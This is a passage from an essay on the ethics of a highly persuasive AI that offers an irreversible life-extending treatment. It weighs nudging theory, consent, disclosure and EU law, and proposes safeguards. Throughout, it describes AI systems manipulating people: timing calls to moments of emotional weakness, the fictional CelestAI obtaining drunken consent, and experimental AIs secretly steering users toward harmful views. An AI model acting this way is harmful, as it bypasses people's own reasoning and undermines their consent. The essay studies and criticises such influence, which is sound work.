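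Sunstein's way of grading paternalism also works poorly for an offerer this persuasive. He counts an engine as moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in front of some choices, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt, and as highly paternalistic if it forbids those choices or makes them extremely difficult. Ruth can refuse her offerer with a one-word text message, so it would count as mildly paternalistic at most. A clumsy pension website with four confirmation screens would count as more paternalistic, even if a third of its users clicked through all four. The size of the obstacles was a fair guide to how much human designers were steering people, but it is no guide to how much this offerer steers them.

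### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, agrees with Sunstein that people need help, because modern life presents more decisions than anyone can think through. But he considers personalised nudging the wrong kind of help, partly because it makes the nudger harder to hold to account. Everyone can see the same warning label and complain about it. If 1,000 people get 1,000 different letters, Ruth and her neighbour can't work out what the offerer is doing by comparing theirs. A general notice that the offerer's letters may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner. This objection is awkward for Sunstein because he wants influence to be both personalised and transparent.

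Koralus also worries that people who are nudged stop learning. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could sensibly take whatever pension their employer provided, because it promised a fixed income. That habit became costly once pensions changed and workers had to plan for themselves. Automatic enrolment protects them from the consequences but may leave them just as unprepared for the next change.

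In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to "Liberal AI", Brendan McCord draws a similar worry from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people's powers of judgement, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets a choice engine settle every important question for ten years keeps all her options but may lose the judgement to use them. McCord cites a study in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work and 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. The ability to choose how to live may not fade in the same way as schoolwork skills. The worry also has little to do with Ruth, who faces a single large decision. One evening call wouldn't weaken her judgement, though it might bypass it.

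As an alternative to nudging, Koralus wants AI systems to ask questions, as Socrates did. He says a person's judgement is in erotetic equilibrium (*erotetic* means having to do with questions) if she would still hold it, by her own standards, after considering any relevant question. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry and defaulting to fish and vegetables, which he would also choose after long reflection. If the app shows a large banner of the most popular dishes, he may order one of those for fear of missing out, but he wouldn't stand by that choice if he thought about it much. A good question can also change his mind, but the new view is his own no matter who asked the question.

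His model is a philosophy tutor who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions and doesn't try to win the student over. The two can end up disagreeing even when both have reasoned well. An offerer following this model might ask Ruth whether she would still refuse if she were sure of staying fit, and whether she would want her granddaughter to stop at seventy-odd. It would also ask how she would feel about outliving her friends. If she had thought about these questions and still said no, the offerer would have done its job.

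That is a much better aim than a high acceptance rate, but questions can steer people too. Koralus admits that a sophist can look like a philosopher, so he requires the system itself to be seeking the truth. Even this may not be enough, because Ruth might have two stable answers. She may reach a yes that survives every later question if the conversation starts with the wedding, but an equally stable no if it starts with her friends who have already died. An offerer that could predict both outcomes would choose her answer by choosing where to begin. Her best protection is being able to ask questions too, and to restart the conversation from a different topic.

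### Easy to refuse and likely to refuse

The bioethicist Yashar Saghai argued in 2013 that a nudge can leave all of someone's options in place and still not preserve her freedom of choice, because she must also be able to resist it easily. He meant that she can notice the pressure and, without much effort, hold back from the response it triggers if she doesn't want what it is pushing her toward.

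For Ruth to be able to resist an offer easily, refusing must take little time, money or embarrassment, and people in her position with good reason to refuse must also be likely to do so. In the switching-cost model of defaults the two went together, because anyone whose dislike of the good outweighed the burden of cancelling would cancel. Persuasion can make people less likely to refuse without making refusal any more burdensome.

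| | People with good reason to refuse usually do | People with good reason to refuse seldom do |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing costs little** | A reminder that Ruth can delete | The offerer's combined methods |
| **Refusing costs a lot** | A large cancellation fee for something most people detest | A threat to withdraw her ordinary care |

It seems that people can be free to refuse an offer even when they are certain to accept it. A devoted mother is free to abandon her children, even though everyone who knows her is certain that she won't, and Ruth might be free to refuse in the same way. This is another reason not to judge the offerer by its acceptance rate alone. But the mother's behaviour still depends on her reasons, because she would send her children away if keeping them at home put them in danger. The 90 people who accepted a treatment that was wrong for them had good reasons to refuse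 it, but they accepted it anyway.

Saghai's condition has a further problem when applied to persuasion. It works well for defaults, which can leave people's wishes much as they were. A worker who doesn't want the pension still doesn't want it after the default is set, so we can ask how easily he could leave. The offerer, however, changes what Ruth wants. By the time the nurse arrives, Ruth wants the treatment, and if she hadn't, she could easily have sent the text message. The same is true of all 990 people who accepted. A persuader that is good enough at changing what people want will always meet the condition, because it tests only whether people could easily refuse what they don't want.

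One could repair the condition by applying it earlier, to the change in what Ruth wanted. Before the offerer rang, she had a view about how long a life should be. She probably could not have easily resisted the change from there, since the offerer picked an evening when she was least able to. But this repair assumes that the earlier Ruth's wishes are the ones to protect, and the later Ruth may disagree.

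### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 standard, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement, works well as long as that judgement doesn't change. Ruth's wouldn't change if she had refused only because she expected to be frail. Suppose instead that she thought her life should end in her seventies and the offerer changed her mind. Before the call, she would have said that accepting was a mistake, but ten years later she says it was the best decision she ever made.

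The later Ruth's opinion deserves serious weight because only she knows what the extra years are like. But an offerer that can get almost anyone to say yes can probably also leave almost anyone content. If it had used the same skill to help Ruth feel at peace with a life of 72 years, she would have died satisfied and grateful for the conversation. She would approve of what the offerer did in either life, so her approval can't show which life was better for her.

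The earlier Ruth is the only judge the offerer hasn't influenced. But if her judgment were always final, much ordinary growth would count as harm. A teenager who finds opera ridiculous may come to love it because a patient aunt keeps taking him. He would have been appalled to learn beforehand that he would love it, but his aunt hasn't wronged him.

The third candidate is Thaler and Sunstein's ideal Ruth, who is fully informed and thinks perfectly. This standard works well for Ruth's dread of clinics, which the ideal Ruth would presumably overcome. It works less well for her view of a good lifespan, because someone has to decide whether that view is a value or a bias. McCord points out that with a choice engine, the engine decides. A person follows its advice, her preferences shift slightly toward what it recommended, and its next recommendation starts from the shifted preferences. Eventually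 its recommendations match her preferences. McCord calls this constitutional drift, and thinks that to the person it feels just like becoming more rational.

*Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, similarly objects that the freedom he values is positive liberty, roughly the freedom to achieve what is truly good for oneself, rather than freedom from interference by others. If Ruth is free when she gets what ideal Ruth would choose, an offerer could override the actual Ruth and claim to have made her freer. Nobody could check its account of what ideal Ruth would choose, and there may be no single answer if her conclusion depends on which question she considers first.

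It may be better to ask how Ruth's values changed than which Ruth is right. If she learned a fact, or noticed that two things she already cares about conflict, she can trace how she got from her old view to her new one. She couldn't do that if a soothing voice had moved her. This distinction is useful, but a skilled persuader could string many such steps together. Say Ruth thinks 72 is the right age to die. The offerer asks whether one more year would be so bad, since she would see her granddaughter qualify as a vet, and Ruth agrees that 73 would be fine. A month later the offerer gives an equally good reason for 74. After thirty of these conversations, she thinks 102 is about right. She would have rejected that age at the start, even though every step was honest and she could see the reason for each one when she took it.

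Most people's values are unsettled enough that a good enough arguer could lead them in several directions like this. When the three judges disagree about a value, the earlier Ruth therefore seems to have the best claim to a veto, because the offerer helped to produce the later Ruth and supplies the only description of the ideal one. The earlier Ruth's claim weakens the more her view depends on a factual mistake. She can also give up the veto. If she says, "Try to change my mind about this, because I'm not sure I'm right," the person she becomes is partly her own doing.

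### Why not let the offerer decide?

Some writers on AI would find this too protective of Ruth's judgement. People learned to distrust paternalism from human rulers, who are no wiser than the people they govern and whom power tends to corrupt. An offerer that is kind and far wiser than Ruth would have neither fault, and it would presumably also be a better judge of which of them should decide. People are poor at spotting flaws in their own decision-making, and the feeling of being in control can mislead them badly. Someone who is afraid of flying may drive across a continent because he feels safer at the wheel, although driving is much more likely to kill him. Ruth's wish to decide for herself could be a similarly misleading feeling.

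If this challenge is right, it also counts against making an offer and leaving people to choose. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, wise machines will supply adults with almost any power, including the power to alter their own minds. If someone ruins himself in one rash moment, nobody may force a cure on him. He was free to refuse the power, but he might have been better off if the machines had never offered it. Anyone making offers who took human weakness this seriously would have to consider withholding some of them, perhaps including an irreversible treatment for people likely to regret it.

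The usual reply is that having better judgement does not entitle anyone to substitute it for someone else's. A chess grandmaster who sees a beginner about to lose her queen knows a better move, but he has no right to reach over and play it, because it is her game. Her right to choose the move doesn't depend on her being correct, or even competent at chess. Renzo's point about imposed ends also applies, since the offerer would be imposing its decision on Ruth even if it aimed only at her happiness. The reply is strongest for decisions like Ruth's, which a person of sound mind makes mainly about her own life. It would be weaker if she were delirious, or if her refusal put other people at risk.

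The offerer could say that it only gives advice, as the grandmaster may do if the beginner wants him to. That would be a good defence if Ruth could have weighed the advice and turned it down. But if the offerer's methods would have produced a yes whatever her reasons were, its judgement settled the matter, just as the grandmaster's would if he moved the beginner's pieces himself.

Ruth could still choose to hand the decision over, as many patients do with a doctor they trust. The offerer's right to decide would then come from her permission, and its wisdom would be her reason for giving it. But an offerer that can persuade 99 per cent of people to accept a treatment can probably persuade 99 per cent of them to let it decide. Her permission would count for much less if the offerer had obtained it with a well-timed call. She also can't tell from a conversation whether the offerer is as kind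 and wise as it seems.

### An AI that needs consent

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012 by a writer called Iceman, a games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Its only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI finds a way to move human minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies. It can't do this without a person's consent, and it can't coerce anyone. Within a few decades, it has gotten almost all of humanity to agree and move in.

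According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the rule requires a person only to say or write the right words, not to understand them or be sober. To persuade David, who is lonely, CelestAI focuses on his lack of success at dating. Lars, who has grown rich from the game, agrees after getting drunk on a single virtual beer, possibly because CelestAI has put alcohol into his blood. He spends a miserable month as a pony before asking CelestAI to alter his mind to make him enjoy it. He complains that CelestAI should have arranged for him to reach this conclusion, then realises, as it stares at him, that it did.

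Lars's drunken agreement is not valid consent by any normal standard. His later request is harder to judge. He makes it himself, gets what he asked for and spends his time happily afterwards. But he would have refused if CelestAI had suggested altering his mind at the start. The month of misery wore him down, much as weekly phone calls might wear down Ruth.

Gwern reports in *MLP* that the story split its readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that the story's world would be hell, but better than the one we have. Readers may disagree partly about whether to judge the ponies' lives by how satisfied they are now, which makes those lives look good, or by how CelestAI got them to agree, which makes them look much worse.

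CelestAI succeeds because the story's author decided it would, so the story isn't evidence that any AI could be that persuasive. Even in the story, the last man on Earth dies without agreeing. The ponies also make the case look easier than it is, because hardly anyone thinks that becoming a pony is good for everyone. Ruth's offerer seems more reasonable, but a fixed belief that more decades are good for everyone would affect its behaviour in much the same way.

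Some acceptances in the story are not suspect. Many of the first people to move are dying. A sober, well-informed person in that position could consent to moving much as a patient consents to a drastic operation, and the consent would be no less valid if everyone in that position gave it. Lars's case differs in how CelestAI got him to accept.

Near-universal acceptance matters for the people who refuse, however the offerer brought it about. As people leave for the game, the world outside loses those who did its essential jobs, and staying gets steadily worse. CelestAI doesn't have to threaten anyone, because each person who accepts makes refusal a little harder for the rest. Something similar could happen to Ruth. When she first said no, she went home to the life she would have had anyway. If 990 of the 1,000 people around her accept, sending the text message will still be easy, but she will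 grow old among friends who don't, and in time there may be few doctors who know how to treat the illnesses of old age.

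## Rules for keeping the influence respectful

A hospital that let the offerer contact its patients would first want rules on how the offerer persuades them, including what it tells them about its methods, how long it talks and when it comes back. The rules couldn't ban persuasion altogether, because some patients would then refuse the offer out of ignorance.

### Disclosing the aim and the method

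Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, set two conditions for influence that doesn't manipulate. The influencer must think the reasons it gives are suitable reasons for the choice. It must also intend to give relevant, truthful information, and not hide anything pertinent to its intentions. In one example, the British tax office wrote to late payers, truthfully, that nine out of ten people pay on time, and the payment rate rose by 4.5 per cent. The letter wasn't manipulative if the officials responsible thought other people's punctuality was a reason to pay.

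The offerer could likewise write to Ruth that 990 of the last 1,000 people accepted. But if its own skill produced that figure, it knows the figure is hardly any evidence about the treatment, so the letter would fail the first condition even though it was true.

Defaults usually come without stated reasons, so Dowding and Oprea count them as manipulative to some degree unless someone explains them. To judge the degree, they propose a hypothetical disclosure test. The influencer imagines honestly explaining what it did and why, then asks how embarrassing that would be and whether the people it influenced would feel manipulated if they heard the explanation. A cafeteria manager could happily announce that she put the fruit at eye level because people tend to take what they see there and she wants them to eat well. A supermarket would be less keen to announce that it sells its eye-level shelves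 to the highest bidder.

The explanation for the evening call would be something like "I rang tonight because you find it hardest to refuse me after your granddaughter has visited." Ruth would probably be furious. She might not mind hearing "I booked you an appointment because many people who want this forget to ask."

Embarrassment is a poor guide if the offerer feels none or sincerely thinks everyone should live longer. Thaler and Sunstein's rule is that governments should use only policies they could defend in public. Dowding and Oprea mention a similar objection to it, that some governments will defend extremely manipulative policies. Ruth's reaction is a better guide, but if the offerer only imagines telling her, it has to predict her reaction and has an interest in the answer, so it would be safer to actually tell her.

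In 2015, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested the common assumption that a nudge stops working once people know about it. Their paper, *Warning*, used hypothetical forms for end-of-life care. The participants were well educated and about 50 on average. They said whether they would want each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers had already filled in each form to favour either comfort or a longer life, chosen at random. Some participants learned about this before they answered and others afterwards. Everyone then answered again on a blank form.

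| Average share choosing comfort | Form favoured comfort | Form favoured longer life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told about the default | 47% | 30% | 17 points |
| Told before answering | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then answering again on a blank form | 47% | 36% | 11 points |

The warning reduced the default's effect but didn't eliminate it. Participants also learned from the warning that others had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to read theirs as a recommendation. The remaining effect is therefore hard to reconcile with Levy's defence of defaults as a kind of advice.

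The default made no clear difference to the broader choice between aiming for comfort and aiming for a longer life. Over three quarters of participants chose comfort, whichever form they received. This suggests that a default could change Ruth's mind about a detail she had never considered without changing her view of how long a life should be. But Loewenstein and colleagues note that in a study of real forms, defaults had a large effect on people's overall goals too.

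In most later experiments, announced nudges still worked. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications and found that announced nudges were slightly more effective than unannounced ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of its corrections for publication bias left no clear difference between the two. Almost nine in ten of the results came from studies of defaults, and only two results came from field experiments.

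These results may show only that people ignore disclosures. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that in several studies about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge after reading a disclosure. In another study, 71 per cent of students noticed a default that nobody had announced. People may therefore have known little more about the supposedly open nudges than about the supposedly hidden ones. A disclosure can also be a nudge itself. Michaelsen describes one that seemed to affect people's behaviour more than the default it disclosed.

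Disclosure removes concealment, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider essential to manipulation, but it doesn't make an influence track reasons, because someone who knows about an influence may still not know how much it has affected her. Dowding and Oprea cite a study of Californian households that received messages about saving energy. Those told that most of their neighbours were already saving energy cut their electricity use the most, yet people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason to do so.

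A far better persuader could also choose its disclosure for effect. "I'll be honest, I rang tonight because I thought you'd be missing her" tells Ruth a good deal, but it might also make her trust the offerer more. The hospital could prevent this by writing the disclosure itself and using the same words for everyone. Disclosing why the offerer picked one sentence out of thousands would be harder, because a full answer might be too long for Ruth to read.

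### Asking everyone to choose

A rule of active choice would require the offerer to ask Ruth for a yes or no, and never to treat her silence as acceptance. Because there would be no default, inertia would not influence her answer.

It is hard to predict how many acceptances the offerer would lose. Lemken's *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (2021) reviews 61 studies. In those that compared a neutral question with defaults in both directions, answers to the neutral question tended to be closer to the results of the default that the designers didn't want. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, however, the neutral question produced almost as many donors as the opt-out form. Lemken warns that the studies are too different to compare easily.

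Active choice also takes effort from everyone, including people who would have been happy with the default. In the earlier model of defaults, people lost 4.5 each on average when the burden of leaving the default was 10. A compulsory question that led everyone to the right answer would be an improvement only if the burden of answering was less than 4.5 per person. That is plausible for a form with two boxes, but not for an evening spent comparing pension funds. For a decision as large and irreversible as Ruth's, the effort of answering is small compared with the harm from a mistake, so active choice seems clearly right.

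But the offerer could still decide when to ask and how to word the question. Even with no box already ticked, the rest of a form can steer people. Lemken describes a study that asked tourists in Indonesia to donate to a conservation group. Suggesting a sum seemed to matter more than whether the form asked them to agree or disagree with it.

### Asking permission before arguing

Another rule could require the offerer to ask Ruth whether she wants to discuss the treatment before arguing for it. This avoids the wrong Davis identified of pressing reasons on someone against her will. It also lets her say what she wants to discuss. She might want to hear about frailty but not about how long a life should be.

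People can give permission for other kinds of influence besides argument. Dowding and Oprea discuss the view that a nudge doesn't reduce someone's autonomy if she has agreed to it, as when she asks a trainer to nudge her into exercising more often. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that many people willingly submit to persuasion to lose weight or learn a skill. If Ruth wants the treatment but dreads clinics, she could ask the offerer to use any honest means to get her to go, and the evening call would then be part of the help she had requested.

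People differ in how much they mind being steered toward something good. Dowding and Oprea think that when a nudge reduces autonomy but improves welfare, the people being nudged should decide how to weigh the two. They apply this to whole electorates and suggest that Swedes might accept more nudging than Americans. An offerer that talks to people one at a time can ask each person how much steering they would accept.

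Requiring the offerer to ask permission has a weakness, because the request is also an attempt to persuade. "Could I tell you one thing that changed your neighbour's mind?" is hard to refuse, and weekly requests become the nagging that the rule was meant to stop. Permission would protect Ruth better if the hospital set the wording of the request, allowed the offerer to make it only once, and made the permission expire after about a month. The offerer should probably use methods stronger than argument only if Ruth gives permission unprompted.

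### Limits on speed, length and personalisation

Limits on speed and length give Ruth time to think of objections and check claims. The best evidence for these limits is that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at roughly human speed and length. But the limits may not help much if a system can find a single sentence that Ruth can't resist.

Limits on personalisation would make that sentence harder to find. Imagine that the offerer has 20 letters, each of which would persuade one person in ten, and that which people a letter persuades is independent of the others. If everyone has to get the same letter, 10 per cent accept. If the offerer can predict which letter would work on each person, it can persuade everyone who would respond to at least one of them, which is

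1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

The whole gain comes from matching letters to people, not from making any letter more persuasive, so a rule covering only the content of each letter would not address it.

Banning personalisation completely would harm Ruth, because the most useful thing the offerer can tell her is how people with her medical history have fared. A better rule would let the offerer use only facts about her that bear on whether the treatment suits her or how to make it easier for her to have. It could use her bone density, and also her fear of clinics, since it could treat her at home, but not the dates of her granddaughter's visits.

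A clever offerer could argue that almost any fact bears on whether the treatment suits Ruth, so it would be safer to withhold some data, such as her calendar, which it could use to time its calls, than to rely on its judgement. The offerer would still learn some of what the hospital withheld by talking to her, including whether she sounds tired. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI system can also adjust its approach to each reply, and can persuade someone over a long exchange in steps too small to notice. A standard letter with her medical facts filled in would reveal much less about her, but she couldn't ask questions.

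### An adviser on the other side

Ruth could also have an adviser she trusts look for what the offerer has left out and make the case for refusing. This would help her notice if the facts were selected in a biased way, which is hard to detect alone.

The calculation about convincing arguments shows how much an adviser might help. If the treatment suits 30 people in 100, and all of them follow the arguments of an unrestrained superhuman persuader, only about 31 choose correctly. Suppose an equally skilled adviser largely offsets the persuader's skill, so that the facts matter more, and people accept the treatment in 80 per cent of cases where it suits them and 20 per cent where it doesn't. Then 80 people choose correctly, compared with 70 if everyone ignored both sides and refused. These figures are invented, and they assume that the truth is easier to argue for when both sides are equally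 skilled. If it isn't, Ruth will hear two persuasive arguments and still not know which is right.

Few people have an adviser who can argue as well as the offerer. Some evidence suggests that a weaker adviser could still help if it knew what the offerer was doing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI system for advice on topics such as managing their money. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to push each person toward a harmful view. About half of the participants used an interface that marked manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained what hidden motive it might serve. They moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 toward the harmful view, compared with 15.3 points for those without the marks.

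It had unusual access, though, because it took each tactic from the AI's plan for its reply. Smith and colleagues also tried a separate language model that saw only the text of the conversation. Its judgements hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. That is discouraging for El-Sayed and colleagues' proposal to train classifiers to recognise manipulation. Ruth's adviser would probably need to see how the offerer chose its words, because it might miss most of what mattered if it saw only the words themselves.

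The AI in this experiment always had a harmful aim. The marks made people think it was less ethical, reliable and capable, and it's unclear whether similar marks would also lead them to reject good advice from an AI. An adviser that made Ruth suspicious of everything could lead her to refuse the treatment for no good reason.

The offerer could also satisfy this rule while persuading the adviser first. If Ruth chooses her daughter, the daughter might be easier to persuade than Ruth. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, it was the people advising a patient who were clearly influenced by the wording. The adviser should therefore get the evidence from a source other than the offerer, and the offerer should have no say in choosing the adviser.

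### Returning after a refusal and undoing an acceptance

A rule that the offerer may return only when something has changed is meant to stop it from asking Ruth again and again until she happens to say yes. But there will be a new study most weeks, and a capable offerer could explain why each one matters to her, so it would nearly always have a reason to return.

It would be better for Ruth to say, when she refuses, what she would want to hear about later. She might ask for a call only if people treated at her age turn out to be fit at 95. For people who don't say, the hospital could allow a single reminder a year later, on a date it has set. The reminder would let some people who refused because of a bad week reconsider, and the offerer couldn't choose when to send it.

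People also need a way to take back a yes, since one weak moment could otherwise settle the matter. Ruth can't undo the treatment, so she would need to be able to withdraw her acceptance before the nurse arrives. The hospital could also require her to say yes twice, a week apart. If she would accept on only 2 per cent of days, and her answers are independent of each other, the chance that she says yes both times is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. Even if the offerer asked her 100 times, her chance of ending up with the treatment would be about 4 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if one yes were enough. Someone who would accept on 95 per cent of days would still say yes both times in about 90 per cent of cases.

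This protection depends on Ruth deciding afresh when she is asked again. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, most of the default's effect carried over to the blank form, perhaps because people had already found reasons for their first answer. An offerer that argued Ruth into her first yes would probably leave her with much better reasons than a pre-filled form would, and it could spend the week giving her more. So the rule should bar the offerer from contacting her while she waits and require someone else to ask the second time.

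### What present rules would reach

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) contains a ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several further conditions hold:

- the technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
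- she makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. Both bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to this part of the Act.

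The evening call might well meet the ban's other conditions, but the harm condition probably exempts the offerer. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which don't bind the courts, place AI applications that aren't reasonably likely to cause significant harm "in principle outside the scope of the prohibitions", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harms covered include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and it matters whether the harm is reversible. A court would have to decide whether several decades of healthy life could count as a harm to someone who hadn't wanted them.

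The Act might apply to the offerer because of the people the treatment doesn't suit. In the earlier example, 90 people out of 1,000 accepted an irreversible treatment that was wrong for them. If the treatment harmed them significantly, the offerer's good intentions would be no defence, because the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate. But it is unclear whether a harm to 9 per cent of people counts as "reasonably likely".

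Under *Recital 29*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the bans shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on explicit consent. This doesn't settle much in Ruth's case, where the question is whether the offerer's influence spoiled her consent.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm that results from persuasion, such as losing money, from harm in the process, such as undermining someone's ability to decide for herself. They argue that existing safeguards concentrate on the results, and this is largely true of the AI Act. There is a case for the Act's harm condition, since fines of that size need a fairly clear trigger and the ban might otherwise cover a fitness app that plays rousing music. But the condition leaves an offerer that does benefit people almost free to manipulate them.

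The EU's Digital Services Act has no such condition. Under Article 25, online platforms may not design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made and making a service harder to leave than to join. These resemble the rules on returning and undoing. But the article covers only online platforms, which are roughly services that publish material for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. It wouldn't stop a hospital's AI system from calling Ruth every week.

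Some AI developers have stricter rules for their own models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if a model is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, a test very close to Dowding and Oprea's. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, and it counted hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering.

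Neither company makes these rules depend on harm, so they could apply to a benevolent offerer. Anthropic's would rule out choosing the evening when Ruth is weakest. OpenAI's rule is less clear, since an offerer that wants her to accept only for her own sake might deny having its own agenda. Companies also set these rules for themselves and can change them. And a model may not follow its instructions reliably. The model in Akbulut and colleagues' study sometimes used manipulative tactics that nobody had asked for.

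### The cost of saying nothing

An offerer could most easily obey all these rules by never contacting anyone, but contact can help people get what they are entitled to. Dowding and Oprea describe an American government office that wrote to people over 65 who might qualify for an income supplement, telling them the maximum they could receive and that applying was simple. Awards rose by up to 340 per cent. Many of those people had been going without money they were entitled to, and their failure to apply earlier was hardly a considered refusal.

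If Ruth refuses because she wrongly believes the extra years would be frail ones, the offerer could correct her in a sentence. If it kept quiet, she would lose decades over a mistake it knew about. Having done nothing would not excuse it, just as leaving the food where it was would not excuse Ivanković and Moles's cafeteria manager. Its silence would not leave her free of influence either, because she may have got the idea from a neighbour or a newspaper, and neither has to follow the hospital's rules.

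Delay can also do harm. Waiting a week for the nurse does Ruth almost none, but she is 70, and a rule that kept the offerer away for five years might mean she never gets the chance to accept. Each restriction therefore needs its own justification, and restrictions on pressure are much easier to justify than restrictions on information. A ban on timing calls by her moods takes away nothing she could use, but a ban on telling her about a new study might keep useful information from her.

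The hardest case arises when Ruth has asked the offerer not to raise the subject again, and it then realises that she has misunderstood something important. If it rings to explain, it overrides her request, but if it doesn't, she may die decades early because of the misunderstanding. It could send her one letter, in wording the hospital has set, saying that it thinks she is mistaken about one fact and will tell her which if she asks. The letter would play on her curiosity a little, but if she threw it away, she would at least know that she had chosen not to hear a correction.
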